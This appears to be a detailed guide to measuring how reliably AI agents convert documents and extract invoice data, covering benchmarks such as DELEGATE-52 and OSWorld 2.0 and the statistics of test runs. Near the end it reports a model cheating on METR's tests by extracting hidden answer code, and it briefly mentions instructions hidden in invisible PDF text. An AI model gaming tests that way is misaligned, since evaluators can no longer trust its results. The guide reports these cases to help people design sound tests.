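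A word count is a much weaker check. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* reports that Shanti Greene, head of data science at AnswerRocket, recommends it for documents that shouldn't change. It would catch a missing page but not a changed number, such as 1,700 becoming 1,100.

An average quality score can also hide such errors. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tests how well AI systems preserve Office files while editing them, and records both a score and a strict pass or fail. On several of its easy tasks, Codex scored 90 out of 100 and still failed. For the office, a PDF with one wrong total is a failure even if the other pages match the original.

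### Round-trip tests and their blind spot

A round-trip test can find lost content even without a correct version of the converted file to compare against. If a spreadsheet is missing a column after being converted to a text format and back, at least one of the two conversions went wrong.

The round-trip test works best when both formats can hold the same information. It works poorly for Word and PDF because turning a PDF back into an editable document is difficult, and that step may cause most of the differences. Comparing the PDF directly with the Word file is simpler.

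Recovering the original file by reversing a conversion also doesn't prove that the converted file was correct. If an agent converts a ledger from dollars to euros at the wrong exchange rate, then converts it back at the same rate, the dollar amounts will match the originals even though every euro amount was wrong. Similarly, an agent could rename letter.docx to letter.pdf and then rename it back. The final hash would match the original, although the agent never produced a working PDF.

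A round-trip test, which converts a file and then converts it back, can reveal a failure but cannot show that the intermediate file is correct. The tester has to open that file, confirm that it has the right format, and compare its contents with the source. If the final file is damaged, the test also does not show which conversion caused the damage.

### DELEGATE-52

The largest use of round-trip testing on AI document editing is a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville published it in April 2026 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 domains, from accounting ledgers and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, several editing tasks, and related files that the model doesn't need, called distractors.

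Every task comes with an instruction to reverse it. In one accounting environment, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. Each instruction counts as one interaction and runs in a fresh session, so the model can't refer back to the original. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, the document should match the original.

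The reconstruction score after k interactions is:

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝₖ/₂)

Here, s is the original document and ŝₖ/₂ is the version after k/2 round trips. The function sim measures their similarity from 0 to 1, and the results are reported as percentages. Laban and colleagues wrote a different similarity function for each domain. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot, but writing the 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not lower it.

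The table gives the scores of six of the 19 models tested and the share of runs that had at least one critical failure, meaning a loss of 10 points or more in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
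| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average after 20 interactions, and the average loss for all 19 models was about 50%. The 25% figure measures how much content was wrong or missing, not how often errors occurred, although IT Brew described the top models as corrupting data "about one-quarter of the time".

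GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were almost 16 points apart after 20. A short test can therefore be a poor predictor of what will happen to a file that an agent edits many times.

Critical failures also accounted for more than 80% of the loss for each of the top three models. A document would come back nearly intact from many round trips, and then one would damage it badly. If the nightly conversions fail in the same way, a person who opens five PDFs and finds no errors has learned very little about the others.

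Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a domain if it scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, qualified in 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain where most models qualified (17 of 19). Even a 98% threshold is lenient for accounts, since a 2% error rate across a night's 180 spreadsheet cells would mean three or four wrong entries.

The weakest models mostly deleted content, while the best mostly changed it. Deletion accounted for only 22–27% of the loss for the two Claude 4.6 models. Better models leave fewer obvious gaps, which is another reason not to rely on word counts.

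### Tools, document size and distractors

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by an average of about 6 points after 20 interactions, even though the tools let them change one line without rewriting the whole file. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

The researchers give two likely reasons why the models did worse with tools. Using tools made the models process two to five times as much input, and models tend to make more mistakes with longer inputs. The models also often used the tools to write out whole files themselves instead of running code. The newer models ran code more often, and their performance dropped less when they had tools.

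Longer documents suffered more damage. In an experiment with GPT 5.4 in five domains, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 97.3 after two interactions and 91.4 after 20, while those of about 10,000 tokens scored 90.1 and then 59.9. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) A test set of one-page letters could therefore make an agent look much safer than it would be with annual accounts.

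Distractors hurt GPT 5.4 more after more interactions. Removing them raised its score from 94.3 to 94.7 after two interactions, and from 71.5 to 77.8 after 20. The office could therefore give the agent only the document it is converting, instead of the client's whole folder.

### How far the results apply to the nightly job

DELEGATE-52 mainly measures what happens when a model rewrites content. Laban and colleagues left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they wanted tasks that required understanding the text. An ordinary conversion from Word to PDF is the kind of task they left out. Their results are a good reason to make the agent use a converter, but they don't show how often an agent using one would fail.

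The harness was also basic, as the researchers acknowledge. Microsoft calls the benchmark a stress test in a follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, and says production systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems, and the follow-up contains no measurements of them. A buyer should ask for the results of the same test with those protections turned on.

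IBM, which also sells agent software, gives a similar view in *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on*. Mihai Criveti, an IBM engineer, was not surprised by the results and said many models begin to struggle at around 10,000 tokens, even if they can accept a million. Neither company disputes that the models damaged the documents.

The scores may be wrong in either direction. An AI judge examined 12,409 editing steps and found that the models had at least partly attempted the task in 94% of them. In about 17%, they had carried out only part of the instruction. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so some scores may be too high.

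They may also be too low for the models now in use. The newest model in the study was GPT 5.4, from March 2026, and nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for its successors. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so later ones may well do better. But an office can't assume they have reached 98%. The benchmark is public, so a software supplier could run it on the current model.

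For a Word file that the agent converts once, the scores after two interactions are more relevant than those after 20. The later scores matter more for the invoice spreadsheet, because the agent edits it every night and an error from Monday is still there on Friday. However, the nightly job repeats one kind of edit, which seems to do less harm than a mixture. When Laban and colleagues repeated the same round trip ten times, GPT 5.4 finished at about 87, compared with 67 when they varied the tasks.

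A loss of 13% would still ruin a set of accounts. The office can avoid most of that risk by having the agent supply only the 60 new rows and using an ordinary program to add them to the end of the file. The existing rows then never pass through the model, though the new ones may still contain mistakes.

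## Checking data extracted from PDFs

Each night the agent adds 60 rows to the invoice spreadsheet, containing 180 values copied from PDFs. Neither a manifest nor a round-trip test can show whether those values are right, so the office has to compare them with the original pages, by hand for a test sample and automatically every night.

### Why PDFs are hard to read

A PDF consists mostly of instructions for drawing marks at given positions on a page. One instruction might place "1,100.00" near the bottom right corner, but often nothing in the file identifies that number as a total or connects it to the word "Total" beside it. The format allows labels for tables and reading order, but many programs that create PDFs leave them out. Software that extracts the text then has to infer from the positions which words form a line and which numbers form a column. If an invoice prints two addresses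 side by side, the software may read straight across and mix them.

A scanned PDF may hold only a picture of each page, so software has to recognise the characters before it can extract any text. This is called optical character recognition (OCR). Some scanners store their own OCR result as an invisible layer of text. An agent that reads this layer can copy errors that a person looking at the page would not see. An attacker can also hide instructions in an invisible layer.

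UiPath's *Analyze Files*, the documentation for a tool in an automation product, explains that a model can receive a PDF as both extracted text and page images, and that the details depend on the model's provider. The office may therefore not know which version of a page its agent reads. The documentation also warns that large or scanned files may fail without an error message.

### From page to spreadsheet row

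An invoice goes through four steps on its way to the spreadsheet, and each can introduce its own errors.

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| File to pages | The agent skips a page | The total is on page 2, so the agent records a subtotal from page 1 |
| Page to text | The agent misreads or "corrects" characters | 1,100 becomes 1,700 |
| Text to field | The agent picks the wrong value or invents one | The due date replaces the invoice date |
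| Field to row | The value changes format or lands in the wrong cell | Invoice 00417 becomes 417, or 3 April becomes 4 March |

Skipped pages are mainly a problem in long files. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. On the long documents, systems lost points mostly by dropping whole records, not by misreading them. Most invoices are short, but a supplier might send a month's worth in one PDF, and the agent could stop partway through.

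*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found that vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, may silently rewrite imperfect text. The knowledge of language that helps them read a blurred word can also lead them to replace an unusual one. This is dangerous for invoice numbers, where an odd string of characters may be correct.

The agent then has to choose among similar values. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested several models on 750 bank-style documents and found that dates were the hardest field for every commercial system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 99% of the correct dates (304) but also returned 686 wrong ones. That model is now old, but the office can still reduce the risk by telling the agent exactly which date to extract.

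Invented values often come from fields that the agent hasn't been told it can leave empty, so the instructions should explicitly allow "not found". Kumar (2026) observed in *Beyond Logprobs* that a model asked to fill a particular field tends to produce a plausible value even when the document doesn't contain one.

For the last step, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends storing the printed text separately from the converted value. If one column holds "1.250,00 EUR" and the next holds 1.25, a reviewer can see that the agent read the page correctly but misinterpreted the separators when converting the number.

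### Measuring accuracy

The office needs at least three measures, which it can calculate from a sample of invoices that someone has read by hand:

- **Field accuracy** = correct values ÷ values checked
- **Whole-document accuracy** = invoices with every value correct ÷ invoices checked
- **Omission rate** = printed values that the agent left out ÷ printed values it should have copied

A test should also count invented values. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and Pennington, 2026), a different benchmark from the one of the same name above, argues that a test must distinguish inventions from omissions. An omission leaves a blank cell that someone can notice, but an invented value usually goes unnoticed. An agent could also get an omission rate of zero by guessing every value it can't read.

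High field accuracy can still leave many wrong invoices. Suppose the agent gets each of the three fields right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, so that a mistake in one field says nothing about the others. The share of fully correct invoices is then:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.970, or 97%

At 60 invoices a night, the other 3% comes to an average of 1.8 wrong invoices a night, or around 650 a year. If each invoice had 20 fields and each field was extracted correctly 99% of the time, only 82% of invoices would be fully correct.

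Errors are rarely independent in practice, since a bad scan can spoil all three fields at once. The share of invoices affected could range from 1%, if the errors in all three fields always fell on the same invoices, to 3%, if no two errors ever did. The estimate of two a night is therefore close to the worst case for these accuracies, and the office should measure whole-document accuracy directly instead of calculating it.

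A test of the agent should report accuracy separately for each field and each regular supplier. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) found that layout was the main influence on how hard an invoice was to read, so an agent with 99% accuracy overall could still get one supplier's total wrong every month.

### What the parsing benchmarks measure

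Researchers test PDF reading with parsing benchmarks, which measure how well a system reproduces everything on a page, and extraction benchmarks, which measure whether it returns particular values. Extraction benchmarks are more relevant to the nightly job, but parsing scores are more common.

OmniDocBench is the most widely used document-parsing benchmark, according to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026). Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages of ten document types, and its overall score averages the results for text, formulas and tables. The top systems are nearly tied. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists TeleOCR at 96.87 out of 100, Xiaomi's own system at 96.83 and OvisOCR2 at 96.58.

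The text score counts how many characters in the extracted text would have to change to match the correct text. On a page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit in an invoice total lowers the score by only 0.05 percentage points, so these scores don't mean that about 97% of invoice totals would be right.

olmOCR-Bench avoids some of this averaging. It has about 1,400 pages and a set of pass-or-fail tests, such as whether a certain phrase appears exactly, as *olmOCR 2* (2025) explains. In results that *Falcon Perception* (2026) published in March, Mistral OCR 3 passed an average of 81.7% across eight categories, but under half in its weakest. The benchmark doesn't measure the quality of the full output, so an error that no test covers costs nothing.

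Systems also do much worse on poor images. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced PureDocBench, which has 1,475 pages in three versions: a clean image, a digitally degraded one and a real capture, such as a phone photo of a printout. The content stays the same, so any difference in score comes from the image. The 58 models tested lost an average of 11.6 points on the real captures. TeleOCR, the OmniDocBench leader, fell from 87.2 to 69.1, while Gemini 3.6 Flash fell only from 80.0 to 75.7 and finished first. Language models generated the pages, which may therefore lack some of the oddities of real paperwork. An office that receives phone photos of receipts should still test those photos separately from clean PDFs.

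*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the harm of each error into account. A single critical error, such as a changed amount, lowers an otherwise correct page's score by at least ten points, however long the page is. On one page, Mistral OCR 4.1 invented a whole table of percentages. An older measure gave its output 98.6, the same score as a correct output, while ParseBench-2 gave it 58.7. The best system overall scored 90.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.7. However, the researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells the top-scoring system, and they chose the penalties themselves.

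### What the extraction benchmarks measure

LlamaIndex also produced ExtractBench, which has 370 documents, and its own product again came first, with 95.6%. Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 93.6%. The results on supply-chain and other transactional documents are more relevant to the nightly job than the overall ranking. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 99.0% on these, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 98.2%. The 99% in the example above is therefore plausible for a good system, although the office's own invoices could be easier or harder.

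Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench Pro*, made a harder successor in November. It has 100 generated documents, averaging 26 pages, with features such as charts, unusual definitions and notes that change the meaning of a table. Its main measure, value F1, penalises both missing and invented values:

F1 = 2 × correct values ÷ (values returned + values expected)

| System | Average value F1 | Documents with no errors |
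|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61% |
| LlamaExtract, highest setting | 92.7% | 56% |
| Pulse, an extraction service | 72.1% | 19% |

GPT-6 Astra got more values right on average, but Opus 5.5 produced more documents with no errors. An office that has to open and correct every faulty document might therefore prefer Opus 5.5.

The results also show that errors cluster strongly. One misunderstanding can cause errors across a large part of a document. In one example, an extractor that overlooked a note about replaced tables would get 308 of 3,986 values wrong. If a system got each value wrong independently 4% of the time, almost none of the many documents with hundreds of values would be perfect.

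The 61% figure does not predict how systems would do on ordinary invoices, because the researchers made the documents harder when their trial systems did too well on them, and they ran each system only once per document. The benchmark is better evidence that a system can have a high average score and still make errors in many documents.

### Checks that need no answer key

Nobody will read all 60 invoices by hand each night, but a script can look for signs of trouble without knowing the correct values.

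*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, describes a check that the net amount plus tax equals the gross amount. The office needs only the total, but the agent should also extract the other two amounts so that the script can do the sum. This would catch 1,100 misread as 1,700, but not an agent that copied all three amounts from the wrong invoice in the same PDF, since those would also add up. Lonkar warns about such coincidental matches and recommends reporting the result of the sum separately from the evidence for each value. A correct invoice can also fail the check because of a discount or deposit, so any invoice that fails should go to a person instead of back to the agent to adjust the numbers.

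The script can reject dates in the future or more than a year old. It can't tell whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March if both dates pass that check, so it should also compare the date with the supplier's usual format.

**Duplicates.** No two rows, new or old, should have the same supplier and invoice number. The script has to compare both fields, because two suppliers may each have an invoice 1001.

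The script should count the new rows and check for unexplained blank cells. If a PDF contains several invoices, the row count should match the number of invoices, not the number of files.

The agent should link each value to the place on the page where it found it, so that a person can check it in seconds. A script can also search the page's text for the value, using a separate OCR program for scans. Jin and colleagues treat a value that appears nowhere on the page as a strong sign of an error, and one that appears several times as ambiguous. A value can be on the page and still be in the wrong field, such as a due date entered as the invoice date.

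The office shouldn't rely on the agent's link to the source without checking it. In the ExtractBench tests in July, the best system scored 84.9% for giving both the right value and the right page, but only 46.4% when it had to mark the exact words. The general-purpose models and coding agents gave no locations by default.

A second model or program can read an invoice without seeing the first result. If the two disagree about the total, at least one is wrong and a person should check the invoice. If they agree, the total may still be wrong, because both can make the same mistake.

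### Why two models can agree on the wrong value

Suppose two models each get 2% of invoice totals wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.04% of invoices. Even if they always gave the same wrong total in those cases, only about one in 2,400 of the totals they agree on would be wrong. But if the second model repeats half of the first model's errors, about one in 98 would be wrong. At 60 invoices a night, undetected errors would rise from about one every six weeks to four a week.

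Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

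Neither study tested invoices, where shared errors could be more or less common. A faded 1 that looks like a 7, for example, could lead both models to make the same mistake.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. Jin and colleagues ran each model five times per document and used how often the answers agreed to predict which values were correct. This scored between 0.54 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because a model that consistently misread a value gave the same wrong answer every time. Combining image quality, position on the page and rules such as the tax sum raised the score above 0.9 on all three sets of documents. Adding a second model then changed the score by less than 0.01.

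A second reading seems to help more when it works differently from the first. Kumar had GPT-4o read each invoice twice, once with a prompt asking for a specific field and once with a prompt asking it to list the values it could find on the page. GPT-4o tended to invent values with the first prompt and miss inconspicuous ones with the second, so the two readings were less likely to fail together. The office could get a similar benefit by combining an ordinary OCR program with a rule for each regular supplier's layout.

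### Setting doubtful invoices aside

The agent can leave a doubtful invoice for a person to check, just as it can file a document under "Needs review". Researchers call this abstention. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who weighed the harm from an error against the harm from not answering.

To test abstention, the office gives each invoice a confidence score, based on the checks above, and ranks the invoices from most to least certain. It then calculates two numbers for each possible cut-off:

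- **Coverage** = invoices the agent handles ÷ all invoices
- **Selective risk** = wrong invoices among those it handles ÷ invoices it handles

Plotting selective risk against coverage shows how much accuracy the office gains for each invoice it sets aside. The figures below are invented and cover 600 invoices from ten nights.

| Coverage | Invoices handled | Wrong invoices | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
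| 100% | 600 | 18 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 540 | 8 | 1.5% |
| 75% | 450 | 3 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |

Setting aside six invoices a night would remove more than half of the errors. Cutting coverage from 75% to 50% would give people another 15 invoices to check each night but leave the error rate unchanged, because the remaining errors look as plausible as the correct values. If the score were useless, the error rate would stay near 3% at every level of coverage.

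The model's stated confidence is a poor basis for deciding which extracted values to approve. When Jin and colleagues limited errors to 10% of approved values, they could approve only 0.1–7% of all values using stated confidence, compared with 49–72% using their combined score. Both results are for fairly small models, and a 10% error rate is far too high for accounts. The approval rates are also for single values, not whole invoices. If the agent could approve 72% of the values in each of three fields, and approvals were independent across fields, it could approve only 37% of invoices in full.

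Kumar reports a more encouraging result. In the highest confidence band, 99.1% of values were correct, compared with about 73% overall. But the whole test had only 267 values, so the true error rate in that band could be several times higher than the observed 0.9%.

The office should choose the cut-off on one set of invoices and measure the error rate on another, since a cut-off can suit the first set by luck. It also has to test the people who review the invoices set aside. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human review as part of the system under test, and Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers accept a wrong value or change a correct one. In the 90% coverage example, ten of the 60 invoices set aside are wrong. If the reviewer misses two, the spreadsheet ends up with ten wrong invoices instead of eight, out of 600.

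## How many test runs an error rate requires

An office can count the agent's errors per file or per run. In the nightly job, a run is one night's work on 200 documents. The rate per file shows how much the staff will have to correct, and the rate per run shows how many nights will have errors.

Suppose the agent handles 200 documents a night, or 73,000 a year, and misfiles 0.1% of them. It makes about 73 errors a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a night without any is 0.999^200, or 82%, so about 66 nights a year contain at least one. An office that reviews its folders could probably tolerate that many errors.

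Destructive errors should be measured per run, because a single bad command can delete any number of files. If one run in a thousand contains a destructive error, the chance of at least one in a year of nightly runs is 1 − 0.999^365, or 31%. Few offices would accept that chance of losing a client's folder. The failures ranked most severe must therefore be much rarer than misfilings, and it takes far more testing to show that they are.

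### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs the job n times and finds no destructive error. The agent may still be flawed and have got lucky. If the true rate per run is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants enough runs that an agent with an unacceptable rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p, so the tester needs about 3/p clean runs. Conversely, n clean runs show that the rate is below about 3/n.

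The tester needs about 3,000 clean runs (2,995 by the exact formula) to claim fewer than one destructive run in 1,000. That would take eight years at one run a night, so the tester has to run the job on many copies of the folders at once. After a month's trial with 30 clean nights, the tester can claim only that the rate is below about 10%.

This standard is usually called 95% confidence. It means that an agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 or worse would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

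If one run fails, the tester has to include the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

For one in 1,000, this raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs.

| Claim about destructive runs | Runs required with no failure | Runs required with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Fewer than 1 in 365 (one a year) | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
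| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The office has to choose its column before the test starts. If it plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 4,700, an agent that destroys something in exactly one run in 1,000 gets a second chance to pass, and would do so nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before any runs. If the office changes the agent's instructions to fix the failure, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different agent. Nights after release can add to the count if their results are checked and the model and harness stay the same.

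Even 3,000 clean runs only rule out error rates above one in 1,000, so the yearly risk of a destructive error could still be as high as 31%. To show that this risk is below 5%, the office would need about 21,300 clean runs.

Common errors take much less testing to measure. If an agent gets 18 of 600 invoices wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 4.7%. That is precise enough to plan how many hours of checking to schedule.

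### Why 200 files in one folder are not 200 tests

Fifteen folders of 200 documents don't provide 3,000 independent tests, because files in the same folder share causes of error. For example, if the agent misunderstands how one client names its subsidiaries, it may misfile all of that client's letters.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here, m is the number of files in each folder. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely the results for files in the same folder are related, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if the files always succeed or fail together. Dividing the total number of files by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent tests they are equivalent to.

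With 200 files per folder and a modest ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11, so the 3,000 files count as about 274 independent tests. If the agent files all of them correctly, the tester can claim an error rate below about 1.1%, rather than below 0.1%. Taking ten files from each of 300 folders would reduce the design effect to 1.45. The same 3,000 files would then count as about 2,070 tests, and if the agent again made no errors, the tester could claim a rate below about 0.15%.

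A tester can't estimate ρ from a test without errors, because there are no errors to compare. The tester has to estimate it from an earlier test that produced errors, or try several values and see how much the answer changes.

The 82% chance of a night without errors also assumed that errors were independent. If the 73 yearly errors were clustered in a few large batches, more than 98% of nights could be free of errors, but on a bad night the agent might misfile all of a client's documents. An office that tried the agent for two weeks would then probably see no errors.

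### Repeating the same task

An agent may handle the same folder differently on two nights, because a model's output is partly random and a small difference early in a run can change the rest of the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises other studies for reporting only the success rate on a first attempt, often from a single run.

Running the same task repeatedly allows two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can ask for five drafts and keep the best. An unattended agent needs to be measured by pass^k because nobody is there to choose among its attempts.

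Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, calculate it by running each task n times and counting the successes, c:

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. If an agent handles a folder correctly in nine of ten runs, 84 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain no failure, so pass^3 for that folder is 0.70.

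The measures can differ widely. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested an agent using GPT-5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of short computer tasks. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a flight-rebooking task 70% of the time, so its chance of three successes in a row is 0.7³, or 34%. Cubing an average across many tasks gives the wrong answer if the agent's success rate differs between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70% in the OSWorld tests but completed 61% of the tasks three times out of three, because it nearly always completed some tasks and nearly always failed others.

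METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the same pattern. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its software tasks six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, ρ would be about 0.67, and six runs of one task would give a tester about as much information as running 1.4 different tasks once each. The office should therefore spend most of its runs on new folders and repeat only some of them.

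Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried to make agents more consistent. Removing the randomness from the model's word choice helped two of three smaller models and made the third worse. Clearer instructions worked better, raising pass^3 from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude. The researchers could see the scoring rules when they wrote those instructions, but an office also knows its own filing rules and can write them down. Even cosmetic differences in the computer used for two of the three runs lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61% to 56%.

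Newer agents seem steadier, although the benchmarks differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in office and business software. Fable 5.1 had an average success rate of 77.8% and completed 73.1% of the tasks in all three attempts. The older Opus 4.8 had a higher average, 79.9%, but completed 71.3% in all three attempts. The difference between the three-attempt rates is two tasks and could easily be luck.

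Three attempts are still far fewer than an agent makes in a year of nightly runs. If the agent reads one supplier's monthly invoice correctly 90% of the time, it has only a 28% chance of reading all 12 of the year's invoices correctly.

An agent can also reach the same result by different routes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent takes the same route each time, which it calls trajectory consistency, separately from whether the outcome is the same. Suppose the agent moves the documents on Monday, then on Tuesday copies them and deletes the originals. Both runs may pass the placement test, but Tuesday's method would lose a document if a copy failed and the agent still deleted the original. The tester should therefore compare the harness's logs across runs as well as the final folders.

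### How the definition of success changes the result

A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), a much harder successor to OSWorld, measures success in two ways. Its 108 tasks, such as submitting an expense claim from receipts scattered across several programs, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. A script checks about 27 points per task. The partial score is the average share of these points that an agent gets right, and the full completion rate is the share of tasks with every point right.

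Claude Opus 4.8, the best system in the original paper, had a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of tasks. Scores have since risen, but the gap between partial scores and full completion remains. The later results below come from Anthropic and Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results.

| Model | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 49.5% | 13.0% |
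| Claude Opus 4.7 | XLANG Lab | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |

GPT-5.5 narrowly beat Opus 4.7 on partial score but completed far fewer tasks. The two results for Opus 5 show why the rows should not be compared too closely. Anthropic used a version of the benchmark with its own corrections to the tasks and grading, and its figures for Opus 5 are seven or eight points higher than the other result.

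A buyer should also ask whether an advertised score measures partial or full completion. OpenAI announced 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a result that Steel.dev lists as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, charts full completion instead.

The gap is even wider in legal work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria on a benchmark whose typical task has 56, but it met every criterion on only 19.1% of the tasks. The failures clustered in the same tasks, as they did in ExtractBench Pro. If they had been independent, a typical task would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing.

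When a test scores attempts on a scale, the results can also depend on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts an attempt as a success if it scores at least 0.75. Its ranking of models by pass^3 stayed similar with pass marks between 0.70 and 0.80 but changed noticeably at 0.90. For the nightly job, the office could count a run as a success even if a few documents end up under "Needs review".

METR's time horizons show the effect of demanding more reliability. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its 80% horizon was just over three hours, according to a weaker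 source, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the horizon by about four-fifths, and 80% is still far too low for a job that handles client files.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Even the existing figures are uncertain for the strongest models. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

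An error rate also depends on which runs count as failures. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored those attempts. METR considered none of these values reliable. An office should keep its answer key where the agent can't reach it and decide before testing to count any run with cheating as a failure.

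*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on tasks that required judgement.

These horizons don't measure how long an agent can safely run unattended. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, and filing 200 documents is likewise mostly a very short task repeated 200 times. A model that can sometimes finish a two-day programming task may still misfile one letter in a thousand.

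### When the office can't afford enough runs

Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $217,000. The nightly job may cost much less per run, but a small accounting office still won't pay for thousands of runs.

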